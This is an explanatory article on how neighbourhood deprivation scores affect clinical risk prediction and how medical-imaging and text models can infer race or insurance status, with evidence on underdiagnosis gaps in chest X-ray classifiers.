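When the American Heart Association released new equations for heart risk in 2023, it removed race and added an optional term for the patient's neighbourhood. A neighbourhood can be a real risk factor, because dirty air and bad housing cause disease. It also correlates with who gets a diagnosis and, in a segregated city, with race. The evidence so far suggests that neighbourhood adds little accuracy to a good clinical model. Whether including it helps or harms patients depends mainly on what the model predicts and how people use the score.

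### How an address becomes a model input

Geocoding software converts an address into map coordinates and finds the census area around them. In the United States this is often a block group, which has between 600 and 3,000 residents. Researchers then look up the block group's 12-digit code in a published table of deprivation scores. *Parental Adverse Childhood Experiences and Health Care Use*, a study of children with sickle cell disease, used this method to give each patient a national percentile for deprivation. If a dataset contains only a ZIP code, the American postcode, everyone in a much larger area gets the same score.

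The score comes from one of several indices, which differ in what they count.

| Index | What goes into it | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Area Deprivation Index (ADI) | 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing | US health research and Medicare payments |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | 16 measures of socioeconomic status, household make-up, racial and ethnic minority status, housing type and transport | US disaster planning |
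| Child Opportunity Index (COI) | 44 indicators of education, health and environment, and social and economic conditions | US research on child health |
| Social Deprivation Index (SDI) | Poverty, schooling, employment, single parenthood, renting, crowding and lack of a car | The new American heart-risk equations |
| Townsend score | Unemployment, crowding, lack of a car and not owning a home | British heart-risk scores |

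A higher score means a worse-off area on every index except the COI, where it means a better one.

### The Area Deprivation Index and house prices

The ADI became popular partly because it seemed to predict outcomes that matter to hospitals. *A Community EcoHealth Index from EnviroAtlas Ecosystem Services Metrics* describes research in which living in the most deprived 15% of neighbourhoods carried about the same risk of 30-day readmission as having chronic lung disease. Below that level, deprivation made no difference to readmission risk.

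Most researchers use the version of the Area Deprivation Index in the Neighborhood Atlas, which the University of Wisconsin maintains. Petterson (2023) showed in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* that this version contains an arithmetical error. The index multiplies each of its 17 measures by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are meant for measures that have been standardised, meaning converted into distances from the national average in standard deviations. The Atlas calculation skipped this step, so it added dollars to percentages.

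Petterson calculated the score for an area with values typical of the 85th percentile of deprivation. The median home value of $96,800 has a weight of −0.0688, so it contributes −6,660 points. The share of residents with incomes below one and a half times the poverty line is 41% and has a weight of 0.1037, so it contributes 0.04 points. Home value and income together make up 98.8% of the total, while the 13 measures that are not in dollars make up less than 0.01%. If the values were standardised, home value would account for 4.5%.

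Petterson's unstandardised index had a correlation above 0.9999 with the Atlas index, while a standardised index had a correlation of only 0.72. The Atlas researchers had answered earlier critics by pointing to nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles that used their index, but widespread use does not show that the index is calculated correctly.

The error makes poor tenants in expensive cities look well off. In the block groups with the lowest home ownership, an average of 21% of residents are poor, but the median home value is about $350,000, well above the national figure. Medicare makes larger advance payments to some groups of doctors and hospitals if more of their patients live at or above the 85th percentile of the ADI. Petterson cites an analysis finding that no block group in Washington, DC, would reach that threshold. An auditor who uses the Atlas to check a model for bias against poor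 patients may likewise be comparing cheap housing with expensive housing.

*Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices* (Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf, 2026) presents ReADI, a corrected version of the Atlas's area deprivation index. ReADI standardises the measures, recalculates the weights from current census data and updates old cut-offs. For example, it counts adults without a high school diploma instead of those with less than nine years of schooling. These corrections moved about 26% of block groups by 20 percentile points or more. The Atlas had tended to overrate deprivation in the rural Midwest and underrate it in cities, most of all in New York State.

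In the 3,332 tracts where the two versions differed most, by at least 40 points, ReADI also explained 6.6 percentage points more of the variation in life expectancy. About 13 million people live in these tracts. Where the versions differed by less than 20 points, neither was significantly better. The mortality data ended in 2015, so this is a fairly limited test, but the case for the correction is based on the arithmetic and doesn't depend on a large gain in prediction.

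### Heart-risk scores that use area openly

British doctors have used neighbourhood to estimate heart risk for almost two decades. The first QRISK score, released in 2007, included a measure of area deprivation, and the 2008 version added ethnicity. QRISK3, the version recommended in the UK, includes both. Scotland's score, ASSIGN, also includes deprivation, as *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine* explains.

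The argument for including neighbourhood is that two people with the same blood pressure and cholesterol may still differ in risk if one has had a harder life. A score that doesn't account for this will underestimate risk in poor districts, and their residents will miss out on preventive drugs. Heart attacks and strokes are also harder to overlook than diabetes, so label bias is less of a concern.

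Neighbourhood predicts heart disease, but it adds little to a model that already has other information. *Socioeconomic Deprivation and the Incidence of 12 Cardiovascular Diseases*, which covered 1.9 million people, added small-area deprivation to models that contained only age. The C-statistic, a version of AUC for outcomes that occur over time, rose by 0.8% for women and 0.5% for men. Models that already include smoking, blood pressure and diabetes would improve less, because deprivation raises risk partly through those factors.

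The American PREVENT equations support this. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2024) added the SDI and laboratory measures of blood sugar and urine protein. Together, the three raised the C-statistic by only 0.004 in women and 0.005 in men. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) refitted PREVENT with and without social predictors, using the records of 554,675 adults, and found almost no difference in ranking or calibration. Some gaps between groups remained. At the 25th percentile of predicted risk, 1.5% of publicly insured patients had an event, compared with 0.7% of privately insured patients.

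British data give only limited evidence of how much a patient's area contributes to risk prediction. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, tested QRISK3 and a proposed successor, QR4, across the UK. They had no Townsend deprivation scores for Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, so they entered zero for everyone there. QR4's C-statistic for women was 0.835 in those three nations and 0.864 in England. The model still worked without the deprivation scores, but the drop can't be attributed to the missing scores alone because the English data also included hospital and death records that the other data lacked.

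A term that barely changes the C-statistic can still change treatment for people near a threshold. Suppose a woman's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years is 2.6% without the neighbourhood term. If living in a deprived area multiplies her odds by 1.2, her risk becomes 3.1%. In 2026 a new American guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the risk at which doctors should consider a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, from 7.5% to 3%, according to Epic, a medical-records company. The neighbourhood term would move her above that threshold. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that the guideline as a whole makes nearly 25 million more adults eligible.

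*Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* entered the Social Deprivation Index (SDI) as missing because the public data from the national health survey don't include it. These national figures therefore can't show how many people cross the threshold for statin eligibility because of where they live.

The best available evidence on whose risk scores change when a neighbourhood measure is added comes from one health system in Nashville. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, calculated scores for 50,123 primary care patients, nearly all with a ZIP-code Social Deprivation Index (SDI). Adding the SDI lowered scores only among non-Black patients. This partly offset PREVENT's larger reduction in scores for Black patients, but lowering other patients' scores does not by itself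 make anyone eligible for a statin.

Wright and colleagues also compared PREVENT at a 3% threshold with the old equations, which included race, at 7.5%. Among patients not yet on statins, the number eligible rose by 32.7% for White patients and fell by 4.7% for Black patients. The whole equation changed along with the threshold, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the SDI. The old equations also tended to overestimate risk, and some patients who lost eligibility may not have needed statins. Still, the result suggests that a ZIP-code score is a poor replacement for whatever the race term was capturing. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* notes that the developers also had data from fewer people when they fitted the version with the SDI. About 80% of PREVENT's participants overall were White.

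### Asthma attacks in coastal Virginia

A heart-risk score uses area as a stand-in for unmeasured exposures. Where researchers have measured the exposures, they can check how much area improves the prediction beyond them. Colen, Werner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors*, which covers childhood asthma in Hampton Roads, a region of seven cities and more than 1.5 million people. They modelled 10,250 asthma visits to a children's hospital and its affiliated clinics between 2018 and 2023, using five air pollutants, the weather, COVID-19 test counts and the COI of each ZIP code.

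Researchers compared a simple regression, a neural network, and a method that builds a short equation from 83 possible terms. On ZIP codes left out of training, the regression explained 27% of the variation in daily visits, the short equation 40%, and the neural network about 65%.

All three linked nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from traffic, to more visits. In the regression, an increase in nitrogen dioxide from 3.5 to 7.5 parts per billion (the middle half of the observed range) raised the visit rate by 27%, while an increase in COI from 28 to 66 lowered it by 23%. A ZIP code with a COI of 28 would have about 1.3 times as many visits per child as one with a COI of 66 and the same pollution readings and weather. If it also had the higher nitrogen dioxide level, it would have about 1.65 times as many (1.27 × 1.3).

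So neighbourhood conditions added information that the pollution readings did not provide. However, the remaining effect cannot all be attributed to poverty. The region had three air monitors, and the researchers estimated pollution everywhere else from those. ZIP codes with a low COI tend to be closer to highways, so the index may partly make up for missing pollution data. The COI also includes environmental indicators. The outcome is the number of visits, some of which may be routine follow-ups. Visits depend on where parents take their children as well as on how ill the children are.

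The results for sulphur dioxide show how location can distort a model's estimates. The gas irritates the lungs, and earlier studies had linked it to worse asthma, but in the regression higher levels were associated with 10% fewer visits. Colen and colleagues point out that richer neighbourhoods in the area tend to be near the coast, where ships emit the gas. The apparent protection vanished in the short equation, which allowed pollutants and the COI to interact, but returned at an even less believable 17% in the neural network, the most accurate of the three models. A health department could reasonably use the network to forecast children's visits next week, but not to decide which pollutant to cut.

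### What an area score leaves out

The average risk in a district can be accurate but still misstate the risk of most people who live there. Suppose a disease affects 10% of poor people and 5% of everyone else. The average risk is 6.5% in a district where 30% of people are poor, and 5.5% in one where 10% are. A model that uses only the district will assign a poor person in the richer district a risk of 5.5%, when their true risk is 10%. It will also rank them below a well-off person in the poorer district, whose predicted risk is 6.5% but whose true risk is 5%.

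People also move. A man who grew up beside a foundry and bought a house in a leafy suburb last year gets the suburb's score, although he has lived elsewhere for most of his life. For diseases that take decades to develop, the current address may be the wrong one to use, and hospitals rarely have the earlier ones.

An index also mixes causes of disease with obstacles to care. Lack of a car appears in four of the five indices in the table. Households without a car may be more likely to live beside a busy road, which would raise their risk of asthma. They may also find it harder to get to a clinic, which would lower their chance of a diagnosis. The two effects can cancel out in recorded diagnoses, as in the earlier pollution example.

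Area can also bring race back into a model that is supposed to exclude it. The SVI does this directly, because the minority share of the population is one of its components. The other indices reflect race through residential segregation, which is probably why the SDI affected Black and non-Black patients differently in Nashville even though PREVENT has no race term.

### When the same variable helps and when it harms

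A hypothetical health system can send nurses to the homes of children with severe asthma to check inhalers and deal with mould. It serves two districts with 1,000 children each. In the poor district, 100 children have severe asthma, compared with 60 in the rich one. Over a year, 70 children from the poor district and 20 from the rich one go to the emergency department with an asthma attack. But only 30 children from the poor district see a specialist, compared with 48 from the rich one, because appointments are hard to get without a car or a flexible job.

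| What the model predicts | Poor district | Rich district | Where the nurses go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit | 7.0% | 2.0% | Poor district |
| Specialist appointment | 3.0% | 4.8% | Rich district |

Both models use district, and both are perfectly calibrated to their labels. Using district directs help to the children who need it more when the label is emergency visits, but away from them when specialist appointments are the measure of need. Without district, each model would give every child the same score, which would remove the benefit of the first model and the harm of the second.

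A model with an accurate label can still do harm if the health system uses its score badly, as the Chicago length-of-stay model showed. Some uses carry little risk, whether or not the score is right. *Integrating Social Determinants of Health With Treatment and Prevention* proposes using the ADI to prompt clinicians to ask patients about social problems and refer them for help. If the area score is wrong about a patient, the clinician will usually find out by asking.

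### Satellite images as hidden proxies

A developer can see that a model uses a deprivation index and look up what the index contains. Newer descriptions of place are harder to inspect. A geospatial foundation model is a neural network that learns from satellite data, typically by filling in hidden parts of images. It turns each small square of land into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes what is there without labelling it.

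In *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place*, Hendrix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of four such models on 82,646 American census tracts. They first predicted 40 measures of health and health behaviour from ReADI, the SDI or the SVI. They then used the embeddings to predict the errors in each index's predictions, and checked the results in ten states excluded from training. On average, the embeddings explained 15% of the variation left unexplained by ReADI, 18% of that left by the SDI and 13% of that left by the SVI.

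The best single result was 54%, for the share of adults who have an annual check-up. ReADI did worse on this measure than guessing the average for every tract. For depression, the embeddings added nothing to ReADI.

These figures may overstate how much information about health the images contain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates the tract-level outcomes from a telephone survey and the make-up of each area's population. An embedding that captures who lives in a tract could therefore predict the estimate without capturing anything that makes people ill. Age is a likely candidate for what the embeddings capture, because ReADI does not include it and the embeddings did especially well on arthritis, high blood pressure and check-ups, which all become more common as people get older.

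The more worrying result for hidden proxies is that the satellite embeddings apparently capture the racial make-up of American neighbourhoods better than their poverty. On average, they explained 41% of the variation in the minority share of a tract's population, compared with about 21% for the poverty rate and 6% for unemployment. A developer could remove race, ZIP code and every deprivation index from a model, then put much of the same information back by adding satellite embeddings to represent "the environment".

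The strong result for check-ups matters for the same reason. Having a check-up measures access to care rather than disease. Embeddings could therefore act as a shortcut in a model trained on recorded diagnoses, as insurance status did in the diabetes example.

None of this shows that any clinical model already uses embeddings this way. The 41% describes tracts, not people, and Hendrix and colleagues warn against applying their results to individuals. But the usual remedy of deleting the offending column would not work, because no single column holds the minority share. The embeddings in the study have between 64 and 1,024 dimensions, and the researchers can't yet say which features of the landscape drive the predictions. Outsiders can't examine AlphaEarth Foundations, the Google DeepMind model behind the 54% result, to find out, because the company has released its embeddings but not the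 model.

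## Can models infer race or insurance status from data that do not state it?

Medical images can contain information about a patient's race even when the data have no column for it, just as satellite embeddings can contain information about the racial make-up of a district. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. On three large American collections of chest X-rays, the networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, and they scored between 0.91 and 0.98 when each was tested on the other two collections. Other networks reached 0.81 on mammograms and up to 0.96 on chest CT scans. Most radiologists had believed that identifying race from such images was almost impossible.

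Networks can learn to encode race while being trained for another task. In *Reading Race*, a preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and added a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86, so the network's features encode race, but it remains unclear whether its diagnoses depend on race.

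### Ruling out the obvious explanations

Gichoya and colleagues found that models given only patients' weights or diagnoses predicted race far less well than models given the image. Differences in weight or disease between the Black and White patients in a dataset therefore do not seem to fully explain how a network can work out race from an image.

| What the model had to go on | AUC for race |
|---|---|
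| Whole chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.61 at best |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 at best |
| Chest X-ray without its brightest areas, mainly bone | 0.94–0.96 |

The networks also recognised race in X-rays with no recorded abnormality, and within groups of patients of similar body mass index.

The researchers then degraded the images to find out which part the network relied on. When they filtered out everything except fine texture, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the network still recognised race. It also did better than guessing on images shrunk to four pixels by four. In most cases it did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole. The researchers could not find any region or feature that accounted for the result.

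The AUC did fall sharply, to 0.75, when the researchers trained a network on data in which each racial group had the same mix of diseases. Matching the groups may have left far fewer images to learn from, which would also lower the AUC, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from removing the differences in disease.

### Insurance type in normal chest X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues found in Michigan that insurance type closely follows age, which makes it harder to study than race. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, tried to remove the effects of old age and visible disease. They kept only frontal X-rays that came from patients under 65, were labelled "no finding" and showed no tubes or other medical devices. This left 36,255 images from a Boston hospital and 6,261 from Stanford. They trained three types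 of network to distinguish public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare) from private insurance.

The best network had an AUC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford, which is well above guessing but too low to predict any one patient's insurance reliably. The other two networks scored between 0.61 and 0.67. When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, all three scored between 0.48 and 0.51, which shows that the real labels correspond to something in the images.

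The networks could have been recognising race and using it to predict insurance, because in the Boston training data 44% of the images of White patients came from people with private insurance, compared with 27% of the images of Black patients. To test this, the researchers gave five standard machine-learning models each patient's age, race and sex without the image, and the best reached an AUC of only 0.59. They also trained and tested the networks on White patients alone, and in Boston the best network's AUC fell only from 0.701 to 0.695.

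At Stanford it fell from 0.68 to 0.65. That experiment had only about 2,500 training images and 298 test images, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

The Boston result is good evidence that the network was doing more than recognising race, but the evidence that it was doing more than estimating age is weaker. The models without images were given age in three bands (under 40, 40 to 49, and 50 to 64), but a network may be able to estimate age more finely from the X-ray. Any link between age and insurance within a band would then help only the network.

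To find where the signal lay, Chen and colleagues divided each Boston image into nine squares. They used one of the weaker networks, which had an AUC of 0.67 on whole images. The AUC stayed between 0.65 and 0.67 when they blanked out any one square, and fell to between 0.59 and 0.64 when they left only one square visible. Of the single squares, the top left corner gave the highest AUC and the bottom right the lowest. The signal is therefore spread across the image, with somewhat more of it in the upper two-thirds.

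The researchers' networks predicted only insurance, and they acknowledge that they did not show that insurance information biases a diagnosis. They consider such bias a reasonable assumption because models could easily learn a link between social position and disease.

### Tissue under the microscope

Pathologists diagnose many diseases from thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides, which hospitals increasingly scan and store as images. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) used 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of Mount Sinai, a health system in New York. They trained models to predict race and age group from slides of each of 25 organs, and sex from the 19 organs that do not themselves identify, or nearly identify, a patient's sex, for a total of 69 combinations of organ and attribute.

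The average AUC for predictions from tissue slides was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. The AUC for race varied widely by organ. It was 0.79 in skin, 0.78 in the stomach and 0.76 in the colon and rectum, but only 0.53 in the pancreas, which is close to guessing. Models therefore seem to infer race much less reliably from tissue slides than from X-rays, and for some organs they can hardly infer it at all.

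Differences in diagnosis explained little of the models' ability to predict race. When the researchers compared only patients whose reports described similar diagnoses, the average AUC for race fell by about 0.01. In a stricter experiment, they trained the models on small groups of cases with similar diagnoses. The average AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.64 for a model trained on the same balance of races without grouping. Groups formed at random gave 0.61, so most of the drop came from training in small groups. In skin, the AUC in the stricter experiment was still 0.73.

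Text descriptions are a rough way to match diagnoses, and two patients in the same group could still differ in how advanced their disease was or why a doctor took the sample.

### Nursing notes without racial terms

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nurses' notes on about 28,000 patients at a Boston hospital and 30,000 at one in New York, all of whom identified as Black or White. They deleted words that state race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". They also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that pointed to race from the New York notes. Models could still tell Black from White patients, with AUCs of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Forty-two doctors who read similarly redacted notes could not do so accurately.

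Mentions of sickle cell anaemia, asthma and diabetes suggested that a patient was Black, and these diseases are more common among Black patients. Other associations are harder to justify medically. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness suggested that a patient was White, although nurses should record these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suspect that staff are less well trained to see them on dark skin. If so, a model that lowers its risk estimate when notes do not mention bruising would underestimate risk more often for Black patients.

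Nurses' opinions of patients also revealed race. The word "difficult" was associated with Black patients in Boston, and "demanding" was in New York. "Difficult" can be neutral, as when nurses call someone whose veins are hard to find a "difficult stick", but phrases such as "very difficult" were also more common in notes about Black patients. In one test, the researchers added a line describing the family as loving and caring to a note that a language model had correctly attributed to a Black patient, and the model changed its prediction to White.

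Notes about White patients also mentioned husbands more often, partly because more of the White women were married, but the difference remained among married women. Even after the strongest clues were deleted from the Boston notes, the model identified race well above chance. So even if a hospital deleted every racial term it could think of, its notes would still reveal race through illness, family and the way staff write about patients.

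### The hospital as a clue

Researchers have no comparable list of words for images, so they have to test possible sources of the signal one at a time. The hospital is a natural source to test first, because hospitals serve different populations and produce slightly different images.

Suppose hospital A sends a research collection 100 tumour slides, 80 of them from patients of African ancestry, and hospital B sends 100 slides, 10 of them from such patients. A network learns to recognise the two hospitals' dyes and gives every slide from A a higher score than every slide from B. Its AUC for ancestry will be 0.85, although it has learned nothing about tumours or patients. On slides from a third hospital, its AUC will be 0.5.

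Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, found that neural networks could identify which hospital had sent a tumour slide, with an AUC of at least 0.96 in each of six cancers. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from many hospitals. Standard methods of evening out the slides' colours reduced the AUC only modestly.

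The researchers then predicted patients' genetic ancestry using two ways of splitting the data. The usual split can put slides from the same hospital in both the training and the test data, while the stricter one keeps all of a hospital's slides together in one set.

| Cancer | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Squamous lung | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Colorectal | 0.88 | 0.80 |

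For breast and squamous lung cancer, the models' apparent ability to identify ancestry from tumour images came entirely from recognising the hospital. For colorectal cancer, most of that ability did not depend on recognising the hospital. The colorectal result is less certain than the other two because the images came from fewer hospitals, which made them harder to divide evenly.

The hospital is a less likely explanation for the Mount Sinai results, because the health system stains and scans its slides centrally. Its patients may still differ in where and why they have samples taken. Chen, Verma and colleagues point out that doctors biopsy psoriasis, a skin disease, more often in some racial groups than in others.

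Differences between hospitals cannot explain most of the race signal in chest X-rays either. Gichoya's networks trained on images from Boston also recognised race in images from Stanford and Atlanta, which they could not have done if they had learned only features specific to Boston's images. Networks trained on images from a single hospital location also recognised race well.

The insurance study lacks this evidence because it trained and tested each network on data from the same hospital. The study argues that differences between hospitals cannot fully explain its findings, since the single hospital in Boston gave the strongest result. But Boston also supplied almost six times as many images as Stanford, which could account for its higher AUC. Testing the Boston network on the Stanford images would be more informative.

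### Machines, settings and views

Images also vary within a hospital. Staff choose the voltage and exposure of an X-ray, and software then adjusts the contrast. If these settings differ on average between groups of patients, a network could learn the differences.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted how many pixels had each shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays, then gave models only the counts, without the images. The best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77, so overall brightness and contrast carry some information about race. Differences in brightness and contrast could reflect imaging settings or the patient's body, since a larger chest or denser bone also changes the shades.

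The same researchers then tested whether the settings mattered for whole images, using only X-rays taken on one model of scanner, at a fixed voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. The AUC for race was 0.99, the same as without these restrictions. This is strong evidence that models do not need differences in voltage, exposure or make of scanner to recognise race. They could still be using differences in the software's later processing or in how staff position patients.

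A patient's position during an X-ray may matter a good deal when a model infers race. If the patient can stand, the beam usually passes from back to front. If the patient is too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed, and the beam passes from front to back. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites Lotter (2024), who found that technical factors such as the view (the direction of the beam) contribute substantially to the recognition of race.

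Sutariya and Petersen's experiments suggest that part of the signal lies outside the lungs. They trained disease detectors on Boston X-rays and measured how well a new final layer could recover race. Cropping the images to the lungs made no difference in Boston, but on Stanford images it lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything around the lungs lowered the AUC further, to 0.57, but also made the diagnoses worse. The edges of an X-ray show the shoulders and arms as well as any markers staff placed there, so this result fits both a technical and a bodily explanation.

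Even the uncropped detectors encoded race much more weakly than the detector in *Reading Race*, with an AUC of 0.64 in Boston against 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views and one image per patient, and varied the images during training. Their test sample had equal numbers of positive cases from four racial groups for each disease. The two AUCs are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the amount of race information in a diagnostic model depends partly on how developers prepare the data.

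The X-ray view could also help explain the insurance result, because Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues included both kinds of frontal X-ray. Publicly insured patients might more often arrive through the emergency department and be X-rayed in bed. A model that uses only the view has an AUC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' rates of bedside X-rays. To reach 0.70, the rates would have to differ by 40 percentage points, for example 70% of publicly insured patients and 30% of privately insured ones. That gap seems too large for the view to be the whole explanation, but it could still supply part of the signal, along with the ward, the machine and markers in the corners of the image.

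### Bodies and the mix of patients

Average differences in body composition are another possible source. There is good evidence against body mass index, since it predicts race poorly and networks recognise race among people with similar values. But the index is only weight divided by the square of height, so two people with the same value can differ in muscle, chest shape and where they carry fat, all of which affect an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of removing bone, which cut off the brightest shades, may have left some bone behind.

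The mix of patients in a dataset can allow a model to predict race even when the body provides little or no information about it. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, studied ultrasound videos of the heart from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. A network trained on the Stanford videos and tested on the Cedars-Sinai videos predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71.

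The researchers then changed the share of men in each racial group. With equal shares, the AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was 0.57. The AUC rose to about 0.84 as the dataset neared the point where all the White patients were men and all the others were women, because the network could predict race by recognising sex. Skewing age had a similar effect. Changing the racial mix, by contrast, hardly affected predictions of age or sex. A list of each patient's other illnesses predicted White race with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the network trained at Cedars-Sinai.

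This explanation is convincing for heart ultrasound, but it does not easily extend to chest X-rays, where age, sex, diagnoses and body build together gave only 0.65. X-rays also show details that a list of diagnoses leaves out, such as how severe a disease is, so the mix of patients may contribute more than that figure implies, though it would have to contribute far more to reach 0.97.

In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three American collections of chest X-rays and tested them on seven from Brazil, Spain, India, Japan, China and Vietnam. Predictions of sex and age remained accurate in most of the seven, but predictions of race differed substantially from what each country's census would suggest. This is evidence against a fixed anatomical signature of race, which a network should recognise in any country. The researchers had no record of individual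 patients' race, and hospital patients may not match the national population. That matters little in Japan, China or Vietnam, where over 99% of people would count as Asian under the American categories.

The networks seem to have learned something particular to American patients or American hospitals. The signal could still come partly from patients' bodies, because Americans who identify as Asian or White are not a random sample of the people of Asia or Europe, and their average build may differ from that of patients in Vietnam or Spain.

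A biological explanation is most plausible for skin slides, because pigment is visible under the microscope. An earlier study by the Mount Sinai group traced part of the race signal to the outer layer of the skin. But AUCs for the stomach and colon were almost as high, which pigment cannot explain.

### Can hardship leave a mark on an X-ray?

For insurance type, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues favour the explanation that chronic stress, poor nutrition and limited access to care may slightly change bones, blood vessels and soft tissue, and that the networks detect these changes. They point out that the upper and middle chest, where the signal was strongest, contains the heart, the large vessels and much of the skeleton.

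The idea is plausible, since poverty affects health, but the study did not test it. It did not measure bone density or blood vessels, and it had no data on patients' diet or stress. The location of the signal is also weak evidence for it. The most informative square was a corner of the image, and Gichoya and colleagues had suggested that markers in the corner of an X-ray might be a clue to race.

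Another difficulty is that the publicly insured group includes people under 65 on Medicare, who usually qualify through long-term disability or kidney failure. Illness may make their X-rays look subtly different, even when the report lists no chest abnormality. A network that detected signs of disability would then appear to detect poverty. Comparing only Medicaid patients with privately insured patients would remove this problem.

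Chen and colleagues accept that positioning, exposure and calibration could also contribute, and call for studies that measure anatomy and imaging conditions alongside social position. A useful study would compare patients with different insurance who had the same view taken on the same machine in the same ward. If the AUC for predicting insurance fell to about 0.5, the signal would have come from the imaging conditions. If it stayed near 0.70, researchers could check whether measurements such as bone density explained the signal.

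In *Discovering mechanisms underlying medical AI prediction of protected attributes*, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of a network's performance they could explain on a different task. They trained networks to predict patients' sex from close-up images of skin lesions, with an AUC of about 0.78. The researchers then identified specific visual signals that the networks could use and calculated how much each contributed. Together the signals accounted for about 44% of the performance, and the source of the rest is unknown.

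## Do diagnostic models use this information, and who is misdiagnosed?

A network that can predict race or insurance type from a scan does not necessarily use either to make a diagnosis. But some groups do get wrong results more often, including patients on Medicaid. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and compared its true-positive rates for patients on Medicaid, patients on Medicare and everyone else, a group that includes the privately insured. On average, the highest and lowest rates were 10 percentage points apart. Medicaid patients had a below-median rate for 10 of the 13 findings.

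The gaps by race (23 points) and age (25 points) were larger, but they were between the highest and lowest of six racial groups and five age bands. The more groups researchers compare, the further apart the highest and lowest will be by chance, especially when some groups are tiny, and Native American patients made up only 0.3% of the sample.

### Ill patients whom the model calls healthy

If a hospital uses a model to decide which X-rays a doctor reads first, the model's worst mistake is to report nothing wrong in someone who is ill. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a follow-up by *CheXclusion*'s lead researchers, measured how often a model gave the result "no finding" to patients who had at least one recorded abnormality. In the Boston data, this happened more often to patients on Medicaid, women, Black and Hispanic patients, and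 people under 20.

The models tended to miss disease even more often in patients who belonged to two of these groups. They missed it more often in Hispanic women than in White women, and most often in people under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. These groups also had fewer false alarms. Random error would have increased both missed disease and false alarms, so the models were biased towards classifying these patients as healthy.

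The Medicaid result has some weaknesses. The researchers left out Medicare patients because their results were too hard to separate from the effect of age, but age may also account for some of the gap between Medicaid patients and those with other insurance, if the Medicaid patients were younger. The hospital data also included insurance type only for patients admitted to intensive care, who are sicker than most people who get a chest X-ray.

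The true gap could also be larger than the measured one. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists miss more disease in Medicaid patients, a model that misses the same disease will be scored as correct.

The pattern did not hold at a research hospital in Maryland, where the models missed disease more often in men and in people over 80. That hospital admits only patients with illnesses its scientists are studying, and its test set had few people over 80.

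### Newer models have similar gaps

CheXzero is a vision-language model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In the Boston data, it too missed disease more often in women, Black patients and younger adults. Women aged 18 to 40 were about 20 percentage points more likely than women over 80 to get a false "no finding".

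The researchers also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its performance differed more between groups than theirs did. The racial comparison may depend on very few people. Black patients make up about 5% of the whole Stanford collection, and a similar share of the 666 images would be roughly 36.

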